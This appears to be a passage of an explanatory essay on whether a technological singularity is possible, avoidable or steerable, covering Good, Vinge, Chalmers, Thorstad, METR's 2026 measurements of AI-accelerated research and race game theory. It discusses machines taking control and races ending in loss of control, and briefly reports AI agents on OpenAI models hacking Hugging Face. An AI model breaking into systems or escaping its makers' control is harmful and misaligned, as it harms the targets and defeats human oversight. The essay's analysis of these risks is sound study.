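# Whether a technological singularity can be steered toward good outcomes, and why to consider it early

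## What a technological singularity is and what is asked about it

A technological singularity is a hypothetical change in which greater-than-human intelligence, most likely in machines, drives technological progress, so that human affairs cannot go on as before. Writers who expect one disagree about when it will come, how fast it will happen, whether people will survive it, and what the term means.

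The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function is no longer well-behaved. For example, 1/x has a singularity at x = 0 because its magnitude grows without bound as x approaches 0. Physicists use the word for places where their equations give infinite answers, which they often take as a sign of a flaw in the equations. An essay from the Institute for Advanced Study gives the example of the early model of the atom as a tiny solar system, in which the electrons should lose energy and crash into the nucleus in far less than a second. Physicists concluded that the model was wrong. The word is similarly ambiguous in discussions of technology, where it can mean a break in the world or a break in someone's model of the world.

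### From von Neumann's remark to Vinge's essay

Later writers trace the idea to an obituary, Ulam's (1958) *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend, a mathematician who worked on subjects from quantum theory to computing, about the ever faster progress of technology. That progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life as people knew it could not continue. This single sentence is weak evidence for any theory of von Neumann's. It does not mention thinking machines, and it comes right after a remark of von Neumann's that humanity might one day lose its curiosity about science. Ulam does not make clear which of the two men chose the word "singularity". In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is one that cannot be removed by multiplying the function by any power of x, and it is hard to know how strictly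 two mathematicians meant the term in conversation. Ulam (1957) also called his first draft of the obituary hasty in a letter to Robert Oppenheimer.

Alan Turing, the British pioneer of computing, came closer to the modern idea. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes his 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them, at some stage, to take control. Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, described how this could happen. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought it might end in a utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

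Six years later, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the argument its lasting form. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

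With that condition, Good concedes that the builders might not know how to control the machine, and he hopes that the machine will explain it to them. Writers who quote the passage often leave the condition out. The philosopher David Chalmers sets out Good's argument in numbered premises in *The Singularity* (2010), but his quotation of the passage at the start of the paper ends at "need ever make".

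Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, linked the word "singularity" to intelligence that creates still greater intelligence. His bibliography, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, gives a 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his first use of the word in print. In that piece he compared the arrival of intelligences greater than our own to the centre of a black hole. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) spread the term. In it he forecast the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways it could happen: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. His argument depended little on which came first. Once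 greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, he reasoned, progress will include the creation of still greater intelligence, on a shorter time scale. Vinge thought von Neumann had been describing ordinary progress. In his view, without superhuman minds the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

### Three senses of the word

By the 2000s, people were using "singularity" to mean several things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, sorted these uses into three schools in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007).

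One school uses "singularity" to mean accelerating change. Technology helps to make more technology, so each period sees more change than the one before, and people who judge the future by their own past will expect too little change. Broderick (2012) finds this idea as early as 1952, in a science fiction magazine essay by Robert Heinlein. Its best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book describes a period of change so fast and deep that it permanently transforms human life. The strong form of the claim is that technological progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when inventions will arrive.

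Vinge's school defines the singularity as the point beyond which people cannot predict the future, because nobody can say what a mind much cleverer than their own will do. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could tell where it would move would have to play at its level. This definition describes a limit on what observers can know and leaves open what happens after that point.

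The remaining sense is Good's intelligence explosion, in which machine intelligence rises rapidly because each generation of systems designs a more capable one. Researchers now ask how much of this process AI has to carry out. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes between a software explosion, which needs only better programs; one that also needs AI to improve chip technology; and a "full-stack" explosion, which needs AI to improve chip production as well. These explosions would differ in speed, since training a new model takes far less time than building a chip factory.

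The mild versions of these ideas support one another, but the strong versions, as Yudkowsky pointed out, contradict one another. Suppose someone describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That contradicts both the horizon school, which holds that nobody can make such a forecast, and the explosion school, which holds that the doublings would speed up once faster minds did the designing.

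The term also has a literal sense, in which some quantity becomes infinite. Suppose that human-level machines double their own speed with every two years of work, as they experience it. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers notes that physics rules this out, though it allows speeds and intelligences far above the human level. He therefore reserves the word for a more moderate "core sense", an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, whether or not any quantity becomes infinite.

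From here on, unless stated otherwise, "singularity" has its core sense of a change driven by greater-than-human intelligence, of the kind an intelligence explosion would bring about. "Superintelligence" means an intelligence far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field; Chalmers suggests a gap at least as wide as the one between a mouse and the cleverest human. The other two senses of "singularity" are poorly suited to asking what anyone should do. If the strong horizon claim were true, nobody could have a reason to prefer one preparation to another, because nobody could predict what either would lead to. Accelerating change is a trend and contains no particular event to prevent or prepare for.

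### The broad sense, and why it takes in catastrophes

Some definitions are much looser. *Models of singularity* (2011) lists, among other meanings in the literature, a "phase transition", a shift to new forms of organisation. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, describes future crisis points at which fundamental transitions are likely. Neither definition requires machine intelligence or a good outcome. Ulam's sentence is equally broad, since human affairs as people know them could not continue after an all-out nuclear war either. Von Neumann, who sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission and chaired a committee on intercontinental missiles, had thought it extremely likely that some calamity would follow soon after the Second World War.

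In this broad sense, a singularity is any abrupt and irreversible break that technology causes. Nuclear war qualifies, and so does "grey goo", a scenario the engineer Eric Drexler described in 1986, in which microscopic self-copying machines eat every living thing on Earth. University of Toronto Magazine's *Not So Gooey After All* retells the scenario and reports an author's judgement that it is unlikely, but an unlikely event can still fit the definition.

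The looseness matters because an event can be a singularity in one sense but not the other. A nuclear war would be a singularity in the broad sense, but it might well prevent one in the core sense. Chalmers counts it among his "defeaters", his word for whatever stops capable agents from building more intelligent systems. Vinge drew a similar line in 1983, when he classed war and plague as physical catastrophes and reserved his new word for an intellectual transition. The science fiction writer David Brin's "negative singularity", which Transpolitica quotes, would be a singularity in the core sense, but a bad one. Technological progress would skyrocket, and people alive today would loathe the result.

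### Six questions

In his abstract, Vinge asks whether such progress is avoidable and, if not, whether people can guide events to survive it. These are two of at least six questions, and much of the misunderstanding in the debate comes from people who answer one and assume an answer to the next.

- Is a singularity possible? This turns on whether anyone can build or become something more intelligent than people, and whether the gain would then feed further gains.
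- Is it likely? Here dates come in, along with money, accidents and the will to go on. Something can be possible for centuries without happening.
- Can it be avoided? The answer depends on whether governments, companies and laboratories could hold back if they wanted to. Vinge thought not, because of competition.
- Would it be good? No forecast of capabilities settles this. It needs a view of what the new intelligences would do, and also a view of what is worth having.
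- Can it be steered? Steering means acting beforehand in a way that predictably makes a better outcome more likely. Merely having some effect is not enough, since almost anything done beforehand will have one.
- Is it worth attention now? Someone who thinks a singularity improbable may still say yes if the stakes are high and early work would help. Someone who thinks it certain may say no, if nothing done today would make a difference.

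In both 1965 and 1998, Good thought ultraintelligent machines were possible and expected them to come, but he reversed his answer on whether they would be good for people. He opened his 1965 paper by declaring that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. That year he also put the machine's value at a "megakeynes", a million times one estimate of what the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world, but warned that "the sign is uncertain". In 1998, in a third-person biographical note for an award ceremony, he returned to the paper's opening sentence and wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction". Barrat reports in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good's former assistant gave him the note after Good's death.

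### Why people ask in public now

For decades the singularity was discussed mostly in science fiction, on internet forums and by a handful of academics, a neglect that Chalmers regretted in 2010. By December 2026 it is in the news, as AI models write most of the new code at the leading laboratories and have begun to settle famous problems in mathematics. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) lists the announcements of a single week in November. A mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Anthropic and its rival OpenAI also posted proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory, five hours apart. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon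 as 2027, with AI already speeding up research in what could become a runaway loop.

People who build and fund these systems now use the word themselves. Elon Musk posted in January 2026 that the singularity had begun, according to Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock*. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that the world is now, as it were, in the singularity, according to a Business Insider report relayed by the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg in *„Чаках това през целия си живот“*. The Vesti.bg article describes Altman's singularity as a period in which capabilities build up quickly and AI systems begin to help develop AI. That matches the start of Good's loop but leaves open whether the loop will run away. The article also discusses an incident in which AI agents running on OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. It treats the incident as a sign of growing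 autonomy, but not as proof that the systems can improve themselves unaided or have escaped human control. Altman also said he expects the outcome to be extremely positive for the world. Whether the outcome will be good is a separate question from whether the singularity has begun, and the speed of recent progress is no evidence that it will be.

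## Why a singularity is thought possible

Good moved from an ultraintelligent machine to an intelligence explosion in a single sentence. Chalmers broke that reasoning into steps, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. In his shorthand, "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" is one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" is superintelligence. The argument then runs:

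1. People will build AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So, absent defeaters, AI++ will arrive before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within thirty years would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100. "Defeaters" are only things that stop capable agents from building such systems. If the word covered anything that could prevent a singularity, the conclusion would only be that there will be a singularity unless something prevents it.

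### Human-level machines, and better ones

Chalmers's main argument that human-level AI is possible relies on brain emulation, which means simulating the brain's inner workings closely enough to roughly reproduce a person's behavior. The brain is a machine in the sense that its parts obey laws. Scientists keep getting better at simulating such systems, and he sees no limit that would prevent them from simulating the brain. A good enough simulation would behave as an intelligent person does.

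Philosophers have disputed every step of this argument. John Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that people are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computer could reproduce human thought. Chalmers replies that the machine need not be a computer. If Penrose is right that the brain uses unusual quantum processes, engineers could use them too. John Searle and Ned Block objected that a perfect imitation of a person might have no mind. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, because a system that acts superintelligently will change the world whether or not it has an inner life. The remaining objection is that something nonphysical steers the brain. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, but he thinks there is little evidence for such a strong form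 of it.

His other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to do it much faster. But Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that intelligence might evolve on very few planets, and anyone wondering about the odds would still live on one of them, so our own existence is poor evidence that the process is easy. In his 2012 reply to commentators, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relied mainly on emulation to support the premise.

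The AI systems of 2026 came from machine learning, which Chalmers had listed as one possible route. Their success removes one of his reasons for caution, that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. It also makes his definition of AI awkward to apply. A system can prove famous theorems but still do messy office work badly, which makes it hard to place on a single scale of intelligence.

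The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, meaning one that its users can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve it to produce geniuses. Brain emulation has the same drawback, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original, although engineers could run the copy faster, duplicate it or modify it. Machine learning looks extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer. A critic of this step would have to hold that humans are at or near a peak of possible intelligence, or that people can build minds as intelligent as their own but no more intelligent. Either would be a strange coincidence, and Chalmers finds neither very plausible.

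### The proportionality thesis

The step from AI+ to superintelligence needs a further premise, and Chalmers uses the proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people can build a system 10% more intelligent than themselves, that system can build one at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on.

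If intelligence rises by 10% each generation, after *n* generations it is 1.1 to the power *n* times its starting level. If superintelligence requires a hundredfold rise, reaching it takes 49 generations (log 100 divided by log 1.1 is about 48.3). That is about half a century at one generation a year, or four years at one a month.

The argument depends on the gains not shrinking too quickly. Chalmers gives an example of failure in which each gain is half the one before, as in 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on. Even with compounding, the total never passes about 1.21 times the starting level. A much slower decline can also prevent a hundredfold rise. If each gain is 95% as large as the last, starting from the same 10%, the total levels off at about seven times the starting level.

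| Size of each gain | After 10 generations | After 49 generations | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 2.6 times | 107 times | none |
| 95% of the previous gain | 2.2 times | 6.0 times | 7.0 times |
| Half of the previous gain | 1.21 times | 1.21 times | 1.21 times |

The top two rows are close together after ten generations but far apart after 49, so someone who watched only the early generations, with instruments of ordinary accuracy, could easily mistake one for the other.

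The arithmetic also assumes that "10% more intelligent" means something. Chalmers admits that for any measure on which the argument works, there is another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He therefore offers a version that doesn't rely on the concept of intelligence. It requires an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, where better programmers can build still better programmers, and it requires other abilities that people care about to increase along with it. Scientific ability is more likely to increase this way than happiness, though a better designer might be better at designing happy systems.

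To support the claim that gains in intelligence would keep producing proportionate gains in design ability, Chalmers compares Turing with an average person. He suggests that the difference between them was small on a scale from mice to superintelligence, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. After one of his talks, a schoolteacher parodied the argument in a way that shows how much it depends on this claim. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a "superteacher" could train still better teachers, leading to a teaching explosion. Chalmers suspects that the parody fails because a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and because the brain's capacity limits what anyone can learn. Machines that design other machines differ from teachers in that they can rebuild what they work on, but this does not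 establish that their gains would stay proportionate.

### Obstacles and defeaters

Chalmers groups the ways a singularity could fail to happen under three headings, including structural and correlation obstacles. Structural obstacles would prevent any ability from amplifying itself. Intelligence might have an upper limit close to the human level, people might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or returns might diminish, which he regards as the most serious of these obstacles. A correlation obstacle would mean that an intelligence explosion had little effect, because programming skill soared without a corresponding improvement in the ability to solve scientific or social problems.

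Manifestation obstacles, or defeaters, are cases where the ability to build more intelligent systems exists but goes unused. Some defeaters are circumstantial. A disaster such as a world war could end technological progress, or resources could run out, as they do in most feedback loops in nature. Chalmers expects there to be enough energy for many generations of AI+, which could also find new ways to exploit it. Other defeaters are motivational. Most people may not want to build the next system, or governments may prevent it. AI+ systems may also decline to build successors, either because their designers made them that way or because they see that successors would not serve their interests. Chalmers considers manifestation obstacles the most serious kind of obstacle, and motives the most likely defeater.

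The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses to Chalmers's paper. By his own rough count in 2012, about four thought a singularity likely, eleven or so leaned that way or discussed it sympathetically, three were mildly sceptical and about seven rejected it outright. The contributors were not a representative sample of experts, and they wrote before the recent advances in machine learning, so the tally is of historical interest. It is more telling that only three of the seven outright sceptics discussed the premises at any length and that, to Chalmers's mild disappointment, nobody concentrated on the proportionality thesis, which he thought might decide the whole question.

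### The case against explosive growth

Twelve years later, the philosopher Thorstad made a thorough case against that thesis in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may approach the human level, but challenges the assumed growth in intelligence. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold, and advocates usually mean something far faster. In a model from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and reaches infinity at 18. Hyperbolic growth of this kind has misled forecasters before. A well-known 1960 model projected that world population would reach infinity in 2026. It is now late 2026, and the United Nations projections that Thorstad cites have the population levelling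 off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad starts from the rule that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and gives four further reasons to expect machine intelligence to level off. One is that good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 only because chip companies kept adding labour and capital as the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold.

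Bottlenecks are another reason for doubt. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and the remaining tenth not at all, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. Chips are also physically hard to keep improving, since the best transistors were already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Ability also seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential increases in computing power produced roughly linear gains in performance. Few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, though the number of transistors on the best circuits grew by about that factor.

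Thorstad also finds two faults in the Turing example. First, it comes from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns stay high over many generations. Second, it confuses intelligence with skill at design. Plenty of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing yet unable to design a computer. Both criticisms seem right, and one favourable comparison cannot support a claim about dozens of successive steps.

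Thorstad's objection does less damage to the rest of Chalmers's argument, which allows decades for intelligence to grow. By Thorstad's figures, an intelligence that doubled every two years would rise a thousandfold in twenty years. Chalmers doesn't need hyperbolic growth, which is Bostrom's assumption. In 2012 he also answered a version of the diminishing-returns objection from the AI researcher Drew McDermott, arguing that even if the quality of thought stopped improving, greater speed and numbers could keep intelligence growing. A being that did in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in years would, he argued, be many levels beyond people, even if a person could have had each of its thoughts.

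The fact that ideas get harder to find does not by itself settle whether a singularity is possible. Suppose that each doubling of AI's ability also doubles the research effort that AI supplies. Doublings then speed up if each takes less than twice as much effort as the last, and slow down if each takes more, though ideas get harder to find in both cases. Moore's law continued for decades despite falling research productivity because more people and money went into research, and automated researchers would add to that effort in the same way. Thorstad says that diminishing productivity is a claim about what a fixed amount of research yields, and so leaves open how much research machines could do. This reply is weaker against the bottleneck objection, since more researchers do not help much if they are all waiting for the same experiments to finish.

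### Measurements of the loop

Much of the work on measuring AI progress since 2025 comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI systems. One of its measures is the time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. According to Marcus in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the best models once managed tasks that would take a person one minute, then two, then four, and the chart reached sixteen hours with Anthropic's Mythos model.

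Thorstad had challenged advocates to produce a measure of performance that grows exponentially. This chart provides one, although hours of human work are not obviously units of intelligence. Marcus also objects that success half the time is a low bar and that the tasks don't measure abilities outside software. Performance is much lower if the bar is 80%, but Marcus grants that the curve keeps the same general shape, so the first objection affects the level of ability more than its growth. The narrowness of the tasks is the more serious limitation. The research group Epoch AI also found a clear acceleration, which seems to have begun in 2024 with "reasoning" models, systems that work through a problem at length before they answer. Its evidence comes mostly from programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers can therefore train models by trial and error. Epoch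 AI warns that progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether the abilities that time horizons measure are feeding back into making better models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October METR had access to the company's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many test scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports the central finding that the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for more kinds of error, METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast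 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI. METR was confident that computing power was not the cause, because the growth of training compute had not accelerated. It also considered a burst of hiring, a large amount of new data and a research breakthrough. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* that any of these could have started the acceleration, but none could explain why it lasted. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, another name for Good's loop.) METR guesses that about 80% of the acceleration comes from AI. If the contributions simply add, AI alone has raised the pace of progress by around 70%.

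Outsiders have to take the 80% largely on METR's word, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. The result also relies on models that the public has never seen. The blogger TheZvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could be consistent with one jump and an otherwise unchanged rate. In the finding's favor, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration,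 and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Other measurements show that a large gain in coding can lead to a much smaller gain in the pace of model development. In informal polls, Anthropic staff told METR that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, and says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In July, METR (2026) estimated how much an eightfold rise in code could speed up research as a whole. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, a standard economic formula gives a speedup equal to the square root of eight, or about 2.8. If AI mostly speeds up the less important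 code, the figure falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. It could be lower still if the new code is wordier than the old, or higher if AI also helps with work other than coding. Anthropic as a whole sped up less than this, to about double its earlier pace. Thorstad's bottlenecks would produce roughly this pattern, though the loop still sped up.

Self-reports deserve particular suspicion. In trials with open-source software developers, METR (2026) found that early-2025 AI tools made tasks take 19% longer (interval 2% to 39%). In a later study, developers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but both intervals included zero. METR thinks the later tools probably did help, but it could not say how much because the developers and tasks that stood to gain most had tended to drop out of the experiment.

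### What the dispute is now about

Anthropic's researchers told METR that progress still comes mainly from people who use AI, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. The designer in Chalmers's chain is therefore still a lab of people using AI tools, but its latest systems are helping it build the next ones faster. This is the beginning of an amplifying loop, observed at one company over one year. It does not test the proportionality thesis, which concerns whether the gains keep their size over many generations.

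Whether AI self-improvement leads to an intelligence explosion depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, as the economics blog Noahpinion puts it. Noahpinion summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who agree that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress has cost more research money than the last. They fit an economic model of self-improvement to the spending record and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely but does not rule it out.

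The technology writer Ramez Naam went further on the same blog in September 2026, arguing that AI could still automate only short stretches of research, that further acceleration would require exponentially more computing power and money, and that progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's report has since weakened the last claim, at least for one laboratory. Naam's newer objection, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is stronger. Using data that OpenAI and Google released on how their own staff use AI, he finds that models manage much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, the one company where METR found the acceleration, so the two findings may differ as much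 because they cover different laboratories as because they use different methods.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the gap to close suddenly. His view, which Noahpinion also reports, is that AI research resembles mathematics in that results can be checked and much of the work consists of persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. In about three years, AI went from adding numbers unreliably to solving one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Automated researchers that think ten times as fast as people and work around the clock would each do around fifty times as much work in a week. The comparison with mathematics is weakest where testing an idea requires a long and expensive training run, which a proof does not. In those cases, a researcher who works fifty times as fast may spend most of the week waiting for results.

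METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, though it changed its mind about them several times during the assessment and has little confidence in the conclusion. Noahpinion doubts that arguing about an explosion is useful, but still expects AI to become superhuman in most fields within relatively few years if progress continues at its present steady rate. People would then reach AI+ through ordinary research, money and chips. How far and how fast AI improved after that would depend on the proportionality thesis, and a single year in which the pace of progress doubled is too short to show whether gains hold steady or shrink by a twentieth each time.

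## Whether a singularity can be avoided

Even if AI systems can keep improving their successors, people might decide not to let them. Chalmers thought that motives were the likeliest thing to stop a singularity. Vinge thought that no decision of this kind would hold. His argument takes up only a few sentences of *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a version of the essay that spread the term, and it has four steps:

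1. Every advance in automation gives its owner an edge in business, in war or even in art.
2. Anyone who gives up the advance loses that edge to a rival who does not.
3. A ban therefore decides only who gets the advance first.
4. So if a singularity is possible it will happen, even if every government understands the threat and is terrified of it.

Vinge applied the same reasoning to safety measures. Rules strict enough to restrain a superhuman machine would also make it less capable than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous design.

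The argument from competition is strongest for ordinary advances. A better logistics program helps whoever owns it, and a company that refuses to use one will lose business to a company that does. The argument is weaker for an advance that produces an intelligence its makers cannot control. Vinge himself wrote that such a machine would be no more humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. In that case, building the machine first gives no competitive advantage, and a selfish competitor who knew this would stop just before building it. But nobody knows how close that point is, and each earlier advance benefits whoever makes it.

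Chalmers reports in a footnote that he asked cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, whether the military or another branch of government would try to prevent human-level AI because of the risk of an intelligence explosion. They agreed that it would not, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first, and a Chinese AI+ (AI of greater than human intelligence) would be far riskier for the United States than an American one. Their reasoning leaves out the possibility that nobody builds it. Chalmers himself thought it entirely possible that people would block the technology by legal, financial and military means, but not obvious that they could do so indefinitely.

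### The technological completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom offers a reason for pessimism that does not depend on rivalry. His "technological completion conjecture", from *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009), holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Funding decisions may speed up or delay particular capabilities, but neglected ones are still developed eventually, either because someone finds an indirect route or because general progress makes the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

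The condition covers research as a whole. A world that banned superintelligence but kept improving chips, brain scanners and mathematics would still meet it, and each improvement would make superintelligence cheaper to build.

Bostrom points out that the conjecture could be false in two ways. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult ever to reach, or people might never develop a technology that they could, even though research continues. A ban on superintelligence that lasted forever would be an example of the second. The conjecture is therefore not evidence that such a ban would fail, since anyone who accepts the conjecture has already assumed that it would. The conjecture also gives no dates, so it is compatible with a delay of many centuries.

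Obtaining a capability is also different from using it, as Bostrom notes. Hunter Ash, an online commentator who opposes the AI safety movement, thinks this distinction disappears for AI. Countries can build nuclear weapons without launching them, but Ash argues that on the safety movement's own view, making a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same action. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, quotes Ash's argument and replies to it. Ash is right about a finished system that its makers cannot contain, but a country could have the chips and researchers needed to train one without starting the training.

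### When racing is the best reply

Vinge's argument resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither defected than if both did. Whether an AI race has this structure depends on what happens to the winner.

The August post gives a simple model in which two sides each choose whether to build a superintelligence or pause. If neither builds, nothing changes and both score 0. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first. The winner may lose control of its machine, which ruins both sides. A side scores 10 if it wins and keeps control of its machine, −10 if its rival does, and −90 if both are ruined. With a 5% chance of ruin, a side that builds alone has an expected score of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5. The table below shows the results, with side A's score first in each cell.

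| 5% chance of ruin | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B pauses, A scores 5 by racing and 0 by pausing. If B races, A scores −4.5 by racing and −14 by pausing. A therefore races in either case, B reasons the same way, and both end up worse off than if neither had built anything. The scores change if the chance of ruin is 20% and everything else stays the same.

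| 20% chance of ruin | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **A races** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

If B races, A still prefers to race, but if B pauses, A now prefers pausing (0) to racing (−10). Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if each trusts the other to stay at his post. The game has two stable outcomes, in which both sides race or both pause, and both sides prefer the pause.

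If winning is worth *W* and ruin is a loss of *D*, the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game when the chance of ruin rises above *W*/(*W* + *D*). That threshold is 10% in the example, where ruin is nine times as bad as winning is good. It falls to 1% if ruin is 99 times as bad, and rises to 50% if the two are equal, which matches Ash's claim that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". The threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose the race, because fear of a rival's victory is a reason to race only if the rival is racing. That fear therefore cannot by itself turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

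The model is sensitive to what leaders want. One reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* objected that an ageing leader might believe that only winning would let them live almost indefinitely, which would raise *W* enormously. The two sides may also disagree about the risk. A government that puts the chance of ruin at 2% is playing the first game even if its rival, which puts it at 20%, is playing the second. The rival then has good reason to expect that government to race.

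Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, found a similar threshold. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated programme, where acceleration by either harms both. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if this shared harm is smaller than what a country gains by accelerating alone. Suppose that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%, and that first place is worth 60 points more than second. The gain is then 12 points, so a shared harm above 12 points makes the race a coordination game instead. When the countries choose again every year, cooperation also becomes easier if the end of the race is likely to be far off and careful work brings large benefits in the meantime.

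Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions behind the usual case for racing to build superintelligence are reasons not to race. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. If both are true, a race risks both a great-power war over superintelligence and a loss of control over it, so a state that puts survival first would want to avoid a race.

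### How much trust a pause needs

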